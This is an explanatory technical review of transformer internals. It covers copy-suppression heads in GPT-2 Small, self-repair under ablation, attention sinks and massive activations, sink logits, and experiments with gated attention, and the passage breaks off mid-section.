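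Reducing the head to copy suppression disturbed the predictions only 23.1% as much as replacing its output with its average did, for a score of 76.9%. The score was 81.1% with the OV restriction alone and 95.2% with the QK restriction alone.

This figure does not measure how often the head performs copy suppression, and other measures give different results. Using the model's loss, which penalizes giving the correct token a low probability, the figure is 82% for the average change, where errors in opposite directions cancel out, but 45% for the average size of the change.

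McDougall and colleagues applied the same procedure to all the heads in the last three layers. L10H7 scored highest, but the procedure recovered more than 50% of the effect for many of the heads, so the 76.9% figure is weaker evidence on its own than it sounds. The case for copy suppression is strong mainly because the weights provide independent evidence for it.

### Why did the head look harmful?

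In the Mary-and-John sentences, the right answer is always a name from earlier in the text. The name movers predict "Mary", and L10H7 detects this prediction and suppresses it, even though it is correct. Other researchers had found "anti-induction" heads that seemed to suppress correct answers in a similar way on repeated sequences of random tokens, where copying is also always right. McDougall and colleagues found that heads with a strong suppressing effect on one task tended to have one on the other. The same mechanism operates in both tasks, where it can only hurt performance.

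In ordinary text, a copied token is often wrong. Suppose a model gives one 90% probability in cases where it is right only 60% of the time, and the remaining probability goes to the true alternative. The average loss is

$$-0.6 \ln 0.9 - 0.4 \ln 0.1 \approx 0.98$$

If suppression lowers the copied token's predicted probability to 60%, the average loss falls to about 0.67, even though the model is less confident in the answer that is usually right. On a test where the copied token is always right, the same change would raise the loss from 0.11 to 0.51.

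A model is well calibrated if the probabilities it gives match how often it is right. Most heads in GPT-2 Small make the model's predictions more concentrated and more overconfident, but L10H7 does the opposite and stands out from all the others. According to one sentence in the paper, removing the head makes the model underconfident, but this contradicts the rest of the analysis. The head makes predictions worse almost as often as it improves them, so it helps only on average over many texts. Half of that benefit came from the 5% of cases where the head had the greatest effect, and 80% of a sample of those cases met the researchers' criteria for copy suppression.

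Better calibration may be a by-product of suppression heads rather than the reason they develop. The researchers also theorize that these heads form to restrain crude copying by earlier heads, and suggest checking whether the two kinds of head emerge together during training.

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied how suppression develops in Pythia, a family of models with saved copies from many stages of training. Early in training, a 160-million-parameter Pythia model prefers the repeated name, "John", and chooses correctly between the names only 31.7% of the time. Some of its heads are already copying "John", but the head that later does most to counter this puts less than 1% of its attention on the second "John". After another thousand training steps, that head puts 85% of its attention there, and the model has begun to recover.

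In the fully trained model, that head reads "John" and directly lowers its logit. When Dahiya and Blondin put the head's fully trained weights into the early model, this closed 35% of the gap between the early and final logit differences. Equivalent transplants closed 68% and 41% of the gap in models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. The order fits the idea that suppression develops in response to copying, but they note that it could also be due to the training data. The transplanted heads may also influence later heads' attention, as S-inhibition heads do, so directly lowering the logit for "John" may not account for the whole gain.

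### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues were surprised that removing all the name movers at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%. In this effect, which researchers call self-repair, later parts of a network compensate for the loss of earlier ones.

Copy suppression partly explains why removing an attention head can change the output by less than the head's direct contribution, even when no other head changes its function. Suppose a copying head adds 3 to the logit of "Mary", a suppressing head responds by subtracting 2, and the rest of the model adds 1, for a total of 2. When the copying head is removed, the suppressing head has no prediction to suppress, so its −2 disappears too and the total becomes 1. The logit has fallen by only 1, which makes the copying head look a third as important as its direct contribution of 3.

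On one task in GPT-2 Small, McDougall and colleagues removed the name movers and measured how much each later component's contribution to the logit difference rose. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total rise. Backup heads also contributed. They attend less to a name when the name movers copy it, so removing the name movers makes them attend to it more and copy it themselves.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separates these two responses in Pythia-410M. It reports that copy suppression fell towards zero as ten retrieval heads, which do the copying in this model, were removed one by one. A second test kept the retrieval heads but blocked their direct input to selected later heads. This alone lifted the copy suppression, while the backup heads barely responded. The suppressing heads therefore seem to respond to the retrieval heads' output, and the backup heads to some wider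 change in the computation.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that apparent self-repair is often opposition that already exists in the intact model. L10H7 fits this description well, since it suppresses less once the copying components are removed. Besides copy suppression, LayerNorm rescaling also contributes to self-repair, and McDougall and colleagues found evidence in the weights that self-repair uses more than the direction that predicts the copied token.

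Ablation is harder to use as a measure of a head's importance when other heads compensate for its removal. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, point out that a common framework for such tests assumes that removing one component has the same effect regardless of which other components are present. One remedy is to remove the main heads twice, once letting a later head change in response and once holding it fixed. The difference between the two results shows how much of the compensation comes from that head. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses this measure to test its own method of finding backup heads, and the method's results correlated positively with the measure in 11 of 12 held-out tests.

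### Suppressing heads in larger and newer models

GPT-2 Small is tiny by current standards, and larger models may not separate the functions of their heads as clearly. McDougall and colleagues found copy-suppressing heads in several model families, including a Pythia model with more than 6 billion parameters and Meta's Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion, though the effect was much weaker in Llama-2. On the Mary-and-John task, the Llama-2 heads did not divide into positive and negative groups at all. The researchers suspect that models with more heads spread each function across more of them, and say they have no mechanistic account of copy suppression at this scale.

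Later work gives some support to the idea that suppression is spread across many heads. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) studied how models list several correct answers to one question without repeating themselves. Most attention heads contributed moderately to both promoting and suppressing tokens. Attention to answers already given also led the feed-forward layers to lower those answers' logits, so part of the suppression happened outside the heads.

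A head can also suppress a word other than the one it reads. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) used the weights of heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B to score each head for relations such as country to capital. A head with a high suppression score for that relation would read "France" and lower the logit of "Paris". The scores correlated with the heads' actual outputs.

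Models trained on narrow tasks provide clear examples. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes a puzzle-solving transformer in which some heads each read the digits already placed in one region of the grid, such as a group of columns, and lower the logits for placing those digits there again. In the list-sorting models of *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), a copy-suppressing head works in parallel with the copying head, so it has no access to that head's prediction and can't be correcting it. It seems to make small adjustments to the copying head's output.

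A recent example of withdrawn attention comes from a model with 12 billion parameters. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" The models repeated the original answer ("Madrid") in 37 to 71% of the cases where they had correctly answered the question without "not".

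In Google's Gemma 3-12B-IT, several heads support the answer "Madrid" by attending to "Spain", and the word "not" weakens that attention. One of these heads, L31H13, reduced its attention to words like "Spain" from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model successfully changed its answer, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when the model repeated its answer. Separate interventions on the attention weights and the value vectors showed that the change came mainly from the attention weights.

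However, failing to withdraw attention was only a small part of why these cases failed. When Yoon and colleagues removed everything that the selected heads read from these words, the model still repeated its original answer 94.9% of the time. Doubling the effect of "not" on selected feed-forward neurons that promote alternatives such as "Paris" reduced repetition to 58.6%.

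## What does an attention head do when nothing is worth reading?

Softmax weights sum to 1, so an attention head always reads something. A head that responds to apostrophes must still distribute its full weight across a text that contains none. If it gives every position the same low score, it still writes an average of unrelated values into the residual stream.

Trained models usually put the unwanted weight on one position, most often the first token, and give that position a value vector close to zero. Such a position is an attention sink. Suppose the sink is position 1, and let $v_1$ be its value after multiplication by the head's output matrix. The head then writes

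$$\text{output} = \alpha_1 v_1 + (1-\alpha_1)\,\bar{y}$$

where $\bar{y}$ is what the head would have written if position 1 did not exist. If $v_1$ is zero and $\alpha_1$ is 0.95, the head writes only 5% of $\bar{y}$. The direction of $\bar{y}$ stays the same, so for this one head an ideal sink works as a global scaling whose factor depends on the input.

### Large weights on small values

Sinks take up a large share of attention. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a typical prompt, Llama 405B, a large model from Meta, puts almost 80% of its attention on the first token. The paper also notes that researchers had described the pattern by 2019, under names such as "null attention" and "no-op".

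One head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the first token. Barbero and colleagues measured the head's value vectors in one example and found that the first token had the shortest and the apostrophe the longest. The head's output is therefore large when the previous token is an apostrophe and small otherwise.

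A strong sink can only silence a head if its value is small, as *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* proves. Suppose the sink receives a weight of at least $1-\epsilon$, the head's output has a length of at most $\delta$, and no value is longer than $V$. Then

$$\lVert v_1 \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V}{1-\epsilon}$$

The other positions share a total weight of at most $\epsilon$, so they can cancel at most $\epsilon V$ of the sink's contribution, where $V$ is the length of the longest value vector. If the sink's weight is 0.95, $V$ is 10 and the output's length is at most 0.1, the sink's value vector can have a length of at most about 0.63.

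The first token's key also tends to be short, which is surprising for a position with such high scores. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) attributes the high scores to the angle between the key and the queries. A dot product depends on both length and direction, and the first token's key points in nearly the same direction as the queries, so it acts as a bias towards the first position.

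### How GPT-2 forms a sink

Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced the sink in GPT-2 Small to an offset in the attention scores. GPT-2 adds a learned constant vector $b_Q$, the query bias, to every query. Leaving out the scaling and the corresponding bias in the keys, the score that position $t$ gives to position $j$ is

$$s_j = (W_Q x_t)^\top (W_K x_j) + b_Q^\top (W_K x_j)$$

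The second term doesn't involve $x_t$. It raises or lowers the score of position $j$ by the same amount for every token that reads it, and in most of the deeper layers it is unusually large at the first position. It becomes large in three steps:

1. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding. The first layer's feed-forward network turns the vector for position 1 into one with extremely large values in a few components.
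2. These values stay in the residual stream, where the key matrices of later layers read them.
3. The resulting key points in a similar direction to the query bias, so their dot product adds a large amount to the score.

To test this account, the researchers changed individual parts of the model while it processed 300 texts of 40 tokens each, drawn from film reviews, mathematics problems and code. They measured the average attention from tokens in the second half of each text to the first position.

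| Change to GPT-2 | Attention to first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the query bias to zero | 0.251 |
| Give position 1 the position vector of position 2 | 0.017 |
| Swap the processed position signals of positions 1 and 2 | 0.035 |
| Swap the unprocessed position signals instead | 0.557 |
| Set the first token's embedding to zero | 0.561 |
| Remove the key weights for the three largest components | 0.367 |
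| Remove the key weights for three random components | 0.563 |

Attention to the first token requires its position vector but hardly depends on which token it is. The two swaps also show that later layers respond to the feed-forward network's output for that vector, not to the vector itself. The query bias explains only part of the effect, since almost 45% of the attention remains without it.

Other models must form their sinks differently, because many have no query bias and some have no explicit position vectors. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that a method for removing sinks from one architecture may not work on another.

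### Massive activations

The extremely large components in step 1 are massive activations, values in a few components of a representation that can exceed the usual size by several orders of magnitude. They mostly occur at the first token and at delimiters such as full stops. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) studies how they arise in the Llama and Qwen families of language models.

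One or two early blocks, usually feed-forward ones, create the massive activations. In Llama 2 7B, the output of such a block grows with the square of its input's component along one particular direction. The first token can attend only to itself, so in each layer the attention block applies the same linear transformation to it in every text. This moves almost any token in first position towards the triggering direction. In the seven models tested, between 98.4% and 99.9% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. Blocks near the end of the network cancel the massive activations by adding large values of the opposite sign.

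In between, massive activations make different tokens look almost identical. For example, the representations (2, 3, −2, 1) and (2, −1, 4, 2) are about 104 degrees apart. If an early block raises the first component of each to 1,000, the angle falls below half a degree. Before the next block uses them, RMSNorm rescales each representation to a standard length, which is 2 for four components. The results are about (2, 0.006, −0.004, 0.002) and (2, −0.002, 0.008, 0.004). The spike alone changes the angle, because RMSNorm scales every component of a vector by the same factor. The rescaling then makes the remaining differences between the vectors tiny.

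The keys computed from such representations are nearly constant and occupy only one or two dimensions. In some heads, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this fixed key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens, and these heads develop sinks. A near-constant input should also make a small value easy to produce, because the value matrix has to suppress only one direction.

Massive activations aren't necessary for sinks, however. Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and varied one part of the setup at a time. They measured the sink ratio, the share of heads whose average attention to the first token exceeds a threshold, and perplexity, a measure of prediction error:

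| Training setup | Largest activation | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Extra RMSNorm after each block | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| Each component squashed separately, no RMSNorm | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |
| Loss computed only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 38,470 | 13.0% | 10.1 |

The second and third models have sinks with much smaller activations, while the last model has enormous activations but relatively few sinks. Massive activations are therefore one way to make a sink's key easy to recognise, but models can learn other ways.

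The sink ratio also depends on the size of each head. With the total size of all heads held constant, it was 11.0% for 512 heads of 8 dimensions and 46.0% for 32 heads of 128 dimensions. This fits the geometric explanation, since a larger head has more dimensions in which to separate the sink's key from the others.

### Idle sinks and broadcasting sinks

A sink can also have a long value vector $v_1$. If most positions attend to such a sink, the term $\alpha_1 v_1$ adds roughly the same vector to all of them. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* calls this a broadcast and distinguishes it from a sink that leaves the head idle. The two can look identical in a map of attention weights.

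Small models trained on artificial tasks developed each kind when the task required it. In one task, a head had to output zero for tokens with a certain feature and reproduce all the others, and it learned a sink with a near-zero value vector. In another, a two-layer model had to add a rotated copy of one token to every position, and the position that received the attention had a value vector as long as those of ordinary tokens.

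Both kinds of sink also occur in DINOv2-G, a vision transformer that divides an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. In the early and middle layers, many sinks had value vectors less than a fifth of the normal length. In deeper layers, other sinks had value vectors of normal length, and their heads' updates were close to rank 1, meaning that every position received roughly a multiple of the same vector.

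The researchers then altered the values to see what the sinks were doing. Setting an idle sink's value to zero barely changed the final representations of the patches, while giving it an ordinary token's value disrupted them. Setting a broadcasting sink's value to zero had a large effect, but replacing it with the value of a sink from another image had a much smaller effect than inserting an ordinary token's value. These sinks must therefore broadcast largely the same content for every image, more like a learned constant than a summary of the picture. The tests covered vision transformers, where every patch can attend to every other. They don't show how common broadcasting sinks are in language models, where the first token can't attend to later ones.

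An idle sink barely changes the representations, whereas a broadcasting sink adds the same vector to all of them. This shift preserves the differences between representations but can change the angles. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) are 16 degrees apart. Adding (10, 10) to both gives (13, 14) and (14, 13), which are still 1.41 apart, but the angle between them is now about 4 degrees. A normalisation layer that rescaled both vectors to their original length would then bring them closer together.

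### A guard against over-mixing

Ordinary attention reduces the differences between token representations. Suppose two tokens each keep three quarters of their own representation and take one quarter of the other's. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) become (3.25, 3.75) and (3.75, 3.25), and the distance between them halves. After ten such rounds, it would be about a thousandth of its original size. Real transformers have residual connections and feed-forward layers that counteract this, but Barbero and colleagues argue that deep models processing long texts still risk mixing their tokens too much. They argue that attention sinks slow this mixing.

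Their argument rests on a bound for how strongly a small change in one token can affect another token's final representation. Apart from constants and the residual stream's contribution, the bound sums over all the paths from the first token to the second, counting each path as the product of the attention weights along it. A three-step path with a weight of 0.2 at each step counts for 0.008. If a sink takes 80% of the attention at every step, the weights fall to 0.04 and the product to 0.000064, which is 125 times smaller. The bound doesn't include how changing a token affects the attention weights themselves.

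To check this in Gemma 7B, the researchers changed one word in a text, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured how far the change spread. When they removed the special token that normally begins the text, the change affected the other representations much more, and the attention patterns became smoother. Gemma relies on that token to limit mixing. However, it learned to do so during training, so the experiment can't show that a model trained without sinks would mix too much.

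The bound also suggests that larger models and models trained on longer texts should have stronger sinks. Barbero and colleagues report both patterns, using Llama 3.1 models of different sizes and models they trained themselves. But Sun and colleagues found almost no difference by text length, with a sink ratio of 46.3% for training texts of up to 1,024 tokens and 46.0% for texts of up to 4,096. When they excluded the early positions from the loss, so that the model learned only from predictions with a long context, the ratio fell to 13.0% without any increase in perplexity.

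Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help heads ignore distant text when nearby words are enough for a prediction. Their result is hard to reconcile with the claim that sinks are necessary for learning from long contexts. It is compatible with the weaker claim that sinks are one way to limit mixing, since a model with few sinks may limit it in other ways.

### Are sinks a defect?

Many researchers have treated sinks as a fault to remove. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) lists the main complaints. Sinks can draw attention away from useful tokens and lower accuracy, and they dominate the attention maps that people use to interpret models. In vision models, they can direct attention to irrelevant parts of an image. They also occur alongside outliers that make it harder to compress a model by storing its numbers at lower precision.

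The last complaint is about massive activations, not sinks. The models with extra normalisation had much smaller activations but almost as many sinks, so it may be possible to solve the compression problem without removing the sinks.

Sinks also cause trouble when a model processes a continuous stream of text and discards old tokens to save memory. Xiao and colleagues, who introduced the term "attention sink", found that perplexity rises by orders of magnitude when the first few tokens are discarded, and that keeping four of them brings it back down (recounted in Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026, *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*). This is evidence that the sinks have a function, because discarding them should do little harm if they are only wasted attention.

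Well-trained models often have more sinks. When Sun and colleagues doubled the amount of training text, perplexity fell from 10.1 to 9.5 and the sink ratio rose from 46.0% to 63.3%. Poorly chosen learning rates tended to lower the ratio. This is only a correlation, and the models trained on late positions show that a model can have a low ratio without predicting worse.

### Tasks that require a sink

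For some tasks, a softmax model cannot avoid having a sink. Ran-Milo proves this for a task in which each sequence begins with a fixed token that carries no content, and one later token is a trigger. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all the tokens so far except the first, and everywhere else it must output zero. The task imitates heads like the one in Gemma that responds to apostrophes.

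The theorem for a single attention layer shows that any model with a small enough worst-case error will, with high probability, put nearly all its attention on the first token at every position except the trigger. If an ordinary token received substantial weight at one of those positions, the value matrix would have to map it to almost zero to keep the output at zero. But the same matrix has to carry that token's content into the average at the trigger, so it can't map the token to almost zero. The first token is the only one whose content is never needed, so its value can be zero.

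Ran-Milo also constructs an attention layer that solves the task perfectly without a sink. It passes each score through a ReLU instead of softmax, so all the weights can be zero at once. In experiments with sequences of 16 tokens, trained softmax models developed strong sinks and ReLU models did not, though both learned the task. This isolates the cause as the requirement that the weights sum to a fixed total.

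The theorem is much weaker for models with several attention layers, where it guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink, at one or more positions. In a trained model with four layers of four heads, one head had no sink. The proof also applies only to models made entirely of attention layers. In a full transformer, a feed-forward layer might cancel some of a head's output, and ordinary text may rarely require an output of exactly zero. So the theorem explains why sinks are a natural solution, but not how many a language model needs.

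Experiments on very small language models also suggest that the need for sinks comes from what a model has to learn. Rizwan and colleagues found that changing only the training objective removed almost all of the sink. However, their models had about a million parameters, and an output gate that removes sinks from large models did not remove them from these, so the result may not hold for larger models.

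The complaints about sinks are therefore compatible with the arguments that sinks are useful. Heads benefit from being able to write nothing, but a sink is an awkward way to do this because it occupies a real position and often comes with massive activations.

### Off-by-one softmax and the sink logit

A small change to softmax lets a head write nothing without using a real token. In 2023, Miller proposed adding 1 to the denominator, which gives the off-by-one softmax:

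$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{1 + \sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

As Wang (2026) explains in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, this is the same as adding a phantom position with a score of 0 and a value of zero. Any weight on the phantom adds nothing to the output. OpenAI's gpt-oss models replace the 1 with $e^b$, where $b$ is the phantom's score. Each head learns this number, called the sink logit, during training.

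A sink logit is equivalent to a gate on ordinary attention. Let $S = \sum_j e^{s_j}$, and let $\text{lse}(s) = \ln S$ be its logarithm. Multiplying and dividing the output by $S$ gives

$$\sum_i \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^b + S}\, v_i \;=\; \frac{S}{e^b + S} \sum_i \frac{e^{s_i}}{S}\, v_i$$

The sum on the right is ordinary softmax attention. Dividing the top and bottom of the factor in front by $S$ turns it into a sigmoid:

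$$\frac{S}{e^b + S} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,b - \text{lse}(s)}} = \sigma\big(\text{lse}(s) - b\big)$$

With scores of 2, 1 and 0, $S$ is 11.11 and $\text{lse}(s)$ is 2.41. The results for two values of $b$ are:

| | Gate | Weights on the three positions | Weight on the phantom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 1 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | None |
| $b = 0$ | 0.92 | 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 | 0.08 |
| $b = 2.41$ | 0.50 | 0.33, 0.12, 0.05 | 0.50 |

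The phantom takes the same fraction of weight from each real position, so the ratios between them don't change. However, the overall level of the scores now matters. Adding 1 to all three scores has no effect on ordinary softmax, but with $b = 0$ it raises the gate from 0.92 to 0.97. If all three scores were −3, ordinary softmax would give each position a third of the weight, whereas the gate would be only 0.13, so the head would write very little.

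The same algebra applies to a sink on a real token. The factor $1-\alpha_1$ from the start of this section equals $\sigma(\text{lse}(s_{\text{rest}}) - s_1)$, where $s_{\text{rest}}$ are the scores of the other positions. So an idle sink is a gate, with the first token's score in place of $b$. Unlike a sink logit, which is fixed after training, that score can vary with the query. Sun and colleagues also describe sinks as implicit gates, partly because learned gates on the heads' outputs removed most of the sinks in their 7B models.

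An explicit sink logit seems to help training slightly. Wang added one to models of four sizes and compared their loss on held-out text with that of standard models, using three training runs for each. The loss was 0.0185 lower at 10 million parameters, which means about 1.8% lower perplexity, and 0.0052 lower at 124 million. At 350 million, it was 0.0103 lower with a standard error of 0.0084, so that improvement may be due to chance.

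A constant sink logit becomes less effective in longer texts, because $\text{lse}(s)$ grows with the number of positions. When $b$ is 2.41, ten positions with a score of 0 give a gate of 0.47. A thousand such positions give 0.99, although none of them is more relevant. The head would need lower scores to keep the gate low in a long text.

Letting the sink grow with the length of the text would correct this, but it can't help a head find one relevant passage among many. Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters to pick the right document from a large collection in its input. As the collection grew, the right document's share of one layer's attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01, while the size of the output barely changed. Adding a sink that depended on length hardly improved retrieval, as the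 equivalence predicts, because a gate shrinks the right document's contribution as much as everything else's. Multiplying the attention scores by the logarithm of the number of documents worked better, because it increases the differences between scores before softmax.

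## What changes when attention is given an explicit gate?

An attention sink lets a head output nothing indirectly, while a gate on the head's output can do this directly. If heads form sinks because they lack a gate, sinks should be mostly unnecessary in models trained with gates.

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of gates in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* by training more than 30 variants of two kinds of language model. They suspected that gates were more useful than earlier work had recognised. One earlier design, SwitchHead, uses sigmoid gates to choose among several sets of value weights for each token. With eight sets, of which each token used two, perplexity was 5.870. When Qiu and colleagues cut the design down to one set, so that the gate only scaled the values, perplexity was slightly lower, at 5.808.

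### Five places for a gate

The experiments tested a sigmoid gate at five points in the attention layer, with a separate gate value for each component. The main comparison used a mixture-of-experts model, which divides its feed-forward layers into many small networks and uses only a few of them for each token. The model had 15 billion parameters, of which 2.54 billion were active at a time, and was trained on 400 billion tokens.

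| What the gate multiplies | Added parameters (millions) | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (standard attention) | 0 | 6.026 | 58.79 |
| Queries | 201 | 5.981 | 58.74 |
| Keys | 25 | 6.016 | 59.18 |
| Values | 25 | 5.820 | 59.17 |
| Each head's output, before the output matrix | 201 | 5.761 | 60.82 |
| The layer's output, after the output matrix | 100 | 6.017 | 59.41 |

Gates on the queries or keys can change only the attention scores. The attention weights still sum to 1, so these gates give a head no new way to reduce its output, and they barely helped. The two gates that helped a lot are applied between the value matrix and the output matrix.

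Extra parameters don't explain the gates' improvement. Adding 16 query heads added as many parameters as the best gate but lowered perplexity only to 5.953. Adding four experts added twice as many and lowered it only to 5.964. A gate with a single value per head added only 1.6 million parameters and reached 5.792, which is 88% of the best gate's improvement. The gates slowed the model by less than 2%.

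The other models were dense, meaning that every token uses all the weights, and had 1.7 billion parameters. Here the researchers narrowed the feed-forward layers to make room for the gates, so the gated and ungated versions were the same size. The improvements were smaller. Gating lowered perplexity from 7.499 to 7.404 after 400 billion training tokens, and from 6.180 to 6.130 after 3.5 trillion. A deeper, 48-layer model trained on 1 trillion tokens improved more, from 7.363 to 7.101.

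Gating also made training more stable. When the researchers raised the deeper model's learning rate to 0.008, training failed without gates, whereas the gated model reached a perplexity of 7.078. They suggest that gates help by shrinking massive activations, which can cause rounding errors in the low-precision numbers used for training. But large values can't be the whole problem, because limiting the outputs of the attention and feed-forward layers to 300, or even 100, did not make the ungated model trainable at this rate.

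The benefit seems to depend heavily on the rest of the training setup. In *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models*, Hang, Yao and colleagues (2026) added the same kind of gate to models with 1.5 billion parameters. The gate lowered the loss by only about 0.004 with ordinary starting weights, but by about 0.047 with much smaller ones. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so the improvements in the Qwen study equal loss reductions of about 0.045 for the mixture-of-experts model and 0.008 for the dense model trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. Small starting weights also made the sinks stronger, so the gate helped most where the sinks were largest, although starting weights affect much else about training.

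### Sinks, activations and long texts

In the mixture-of-experts model, gating each head's output reduced the average attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. In one layer it fell from 83% to 4%. The average of each layer's largest activation fell from 1,053 to 94.

The gates were mostly closed, with an average value of 0.116. Multiplying by the gates reduced the average absolute size of the heads' outputs from 0.71 to 0.05, which is close to the size in the ungated model. Both models therefore write small vectors most of the time, although the ungated model does this with an attention sink instead of a gate.

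A model can also fail to learn this use of its gates. In the very small models of Rizwan and colleagues, the gates averaged 0.686 after a short training run. They were open most of the time, which would explain why the sinks remained. First-token attention ranged from 9% to 46% across three runs of the ungated model, so the comparison was also noisy.

To test the models on long texts, Qiu and colleagues took those already trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and trained them further on texts of 32,000 tokens. They then used YaRN to extend the models to longer texts by adjusting the rotations of queries and keys that mark position. They scored the models on RULER, a benchmark that includes finding facts planted in a long text.

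| Length of text (tokens) | Standard | Gated | Standard with YaRN | Gated with YaRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 88.89 | 90.56 | 82.90 | 88.13 |
| 16,000 | 83.15 | 84.61 | 61.23 | 76.74 |
| 32,000 | 79.50 | 79.77 | 37.94 | 72.88 |
| 64,000 | | | 37.51 | 66.60 |
| 128,000 | | | 31.65 | 58.82 |

Before the extension, the two models did almost equally well at 32,000 tokens, so the sinks were doing little harm there. A large gap appeared only after YaRN was applied, even at lengths both models had been trained on. This suggests that changing the rotations hurts the ungated model's performance more than length itself does. Qiu and colleagues give a plausible explanation: sinks depend on attention scores, which YaRN disturbs, while a gate is computed separately. They concede that they have no rigorous theory of the effect.

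### Which property of the gate matters?

Qiu and colleagues credit the improvement to non-linearity and sparsity (gate values near zero). Removing the sink may also contribute. To separate these three effects, the researchers trained versions of the gate that each lacked some property. The last column gives the share of the best gate's perplexity improvement that each version achieved.

| Gate | Average gate value | First-token attention | Largest activation | Perplexity | Share of improvement |
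|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 | |
| On head outputs, one value per component | 0.116 | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 | 100% |
| On head outputs, one value per head | 0.172 | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 | 88% |
| On head outputs, same values for all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 | 85% |
| On values | 0.221 | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 | 78% |
| On head outputs, kept above 0.5 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 | 48% |
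| On head outputs, ignoring the input | 0.335 | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 | 41% |

Removing the attention sink can account for only part of the lower perplexity, because models that kept their sinks also improved. Sharing the gates across heads left 30.1% of attention on the first token but still gave 85% of the improvement. Keeping the gates above 0.5 barely reduced the sink but gave almost half of the improvement. Sink removal may still matter for extending the model to longer texts.

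The evidence for sparsity is stronger. The version that keeps the gate above 0.5 uses $0.5 + 0.5\,\sigma(x)$ in place of $\sigma(x)$. This gate still depends on the input, but it can never weaken a signal by more than half, and this restriction removed about half of the improvement. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of sparsity, because halving the gate's range also makes it less non-linear.

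The argument from non-linearity starts with the OV circuit, in which the value and output matrices act as a single matrix. In these models that matrix can pass on at most 128 dimensions, the size of one head. A non-linear step between the two matrices lets them compute things that no single matrix could. This would explain why a gate after the output matrix was nearly useless. However, that gate also acts on the sum of all the heads, so it can't silence one without affecting the others.

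Other changes at the same point tested non-linearity. SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, multiplies a number by its own sigmoid. The vector $x$ is the layer's input at the current token.

| Change to each head's output | Is it non-linear? | Perplexity | Share of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by a sigmoid gate | Yes | 5.761 | 100% |
| Add SiLU$(Wx)$ | Only the added term | 5.821 | 77% |
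| Rescale with RMSNorm | Yes | 5.847 | 68% |
| Add $Wx$ | No | 5.882 | 54% |
| Multiply by trained constants | No | 5.917 | 41% |
| Apply SiLU | Yes | 5.975 | 19% |

Normalising each head's output alone gave about two thirds of the improvement with almost no extra parameters. Qiu and colleagues take this as evidence for non-linearity. But two of the linear changes did better than SiLU, a non-linear function applied in the right place.

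The gate that ignores the input and multiplies by trained constants gives the result that is hardest to explain. The researchers suggest that it helps by adding non-linearity. But multiplying by constants is linear, and the output matrix could absorb them, so the improvement has to come from easier training or from chance. The study reports one perplexity for each variant and doesn't estimate how much it would vary between runs, so the smaller differences warrant some caution.

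### Gates on values and gates on outputs

A value gate scales the value at the position being read, so a gate of 0.2 at "Spain" multiplies that value by 0.2 for every later token that reads it through that head. An output gate is set separately for each token doing the reading. Qiu and colleagues think this difference explains why output gates did better. It may also explain why the value gate left a sink of 29.7%, since a head that should contribute nothing at one token but not another must still put its attention weight somewhere. Value gates did reduce the largest activation from 1,053 to 125, which is further evidence that sinks don't require massive activations.

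It isn't settled whether output gates or value gates work better. *A Statistical Theory of Gated Attention* (2026) reports a smaller comparison in which value gates had the lowest perplexity at all eight points measured during training. When training ended, after about 4.6 billion tokens, perplexity was 6.790 with standard attention, 6.771 with output gates and 6.759 with value gates, but each figure is the average of only two runs. These gates used the tanh function, which ranges from −1 to 1 and so can reverse a signal as well as weaken it. On four language tests, each type of gate did better on two.

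Because an output gate leaves the attention weights untouched, a head may still concentrate too heavily on a few tokens. *Affine-Scaled Attention* therefore changes the weights themselves:

$$\alpha_i' = a\,\alpha_i + \frac{\bar{a} - a}{N}$$

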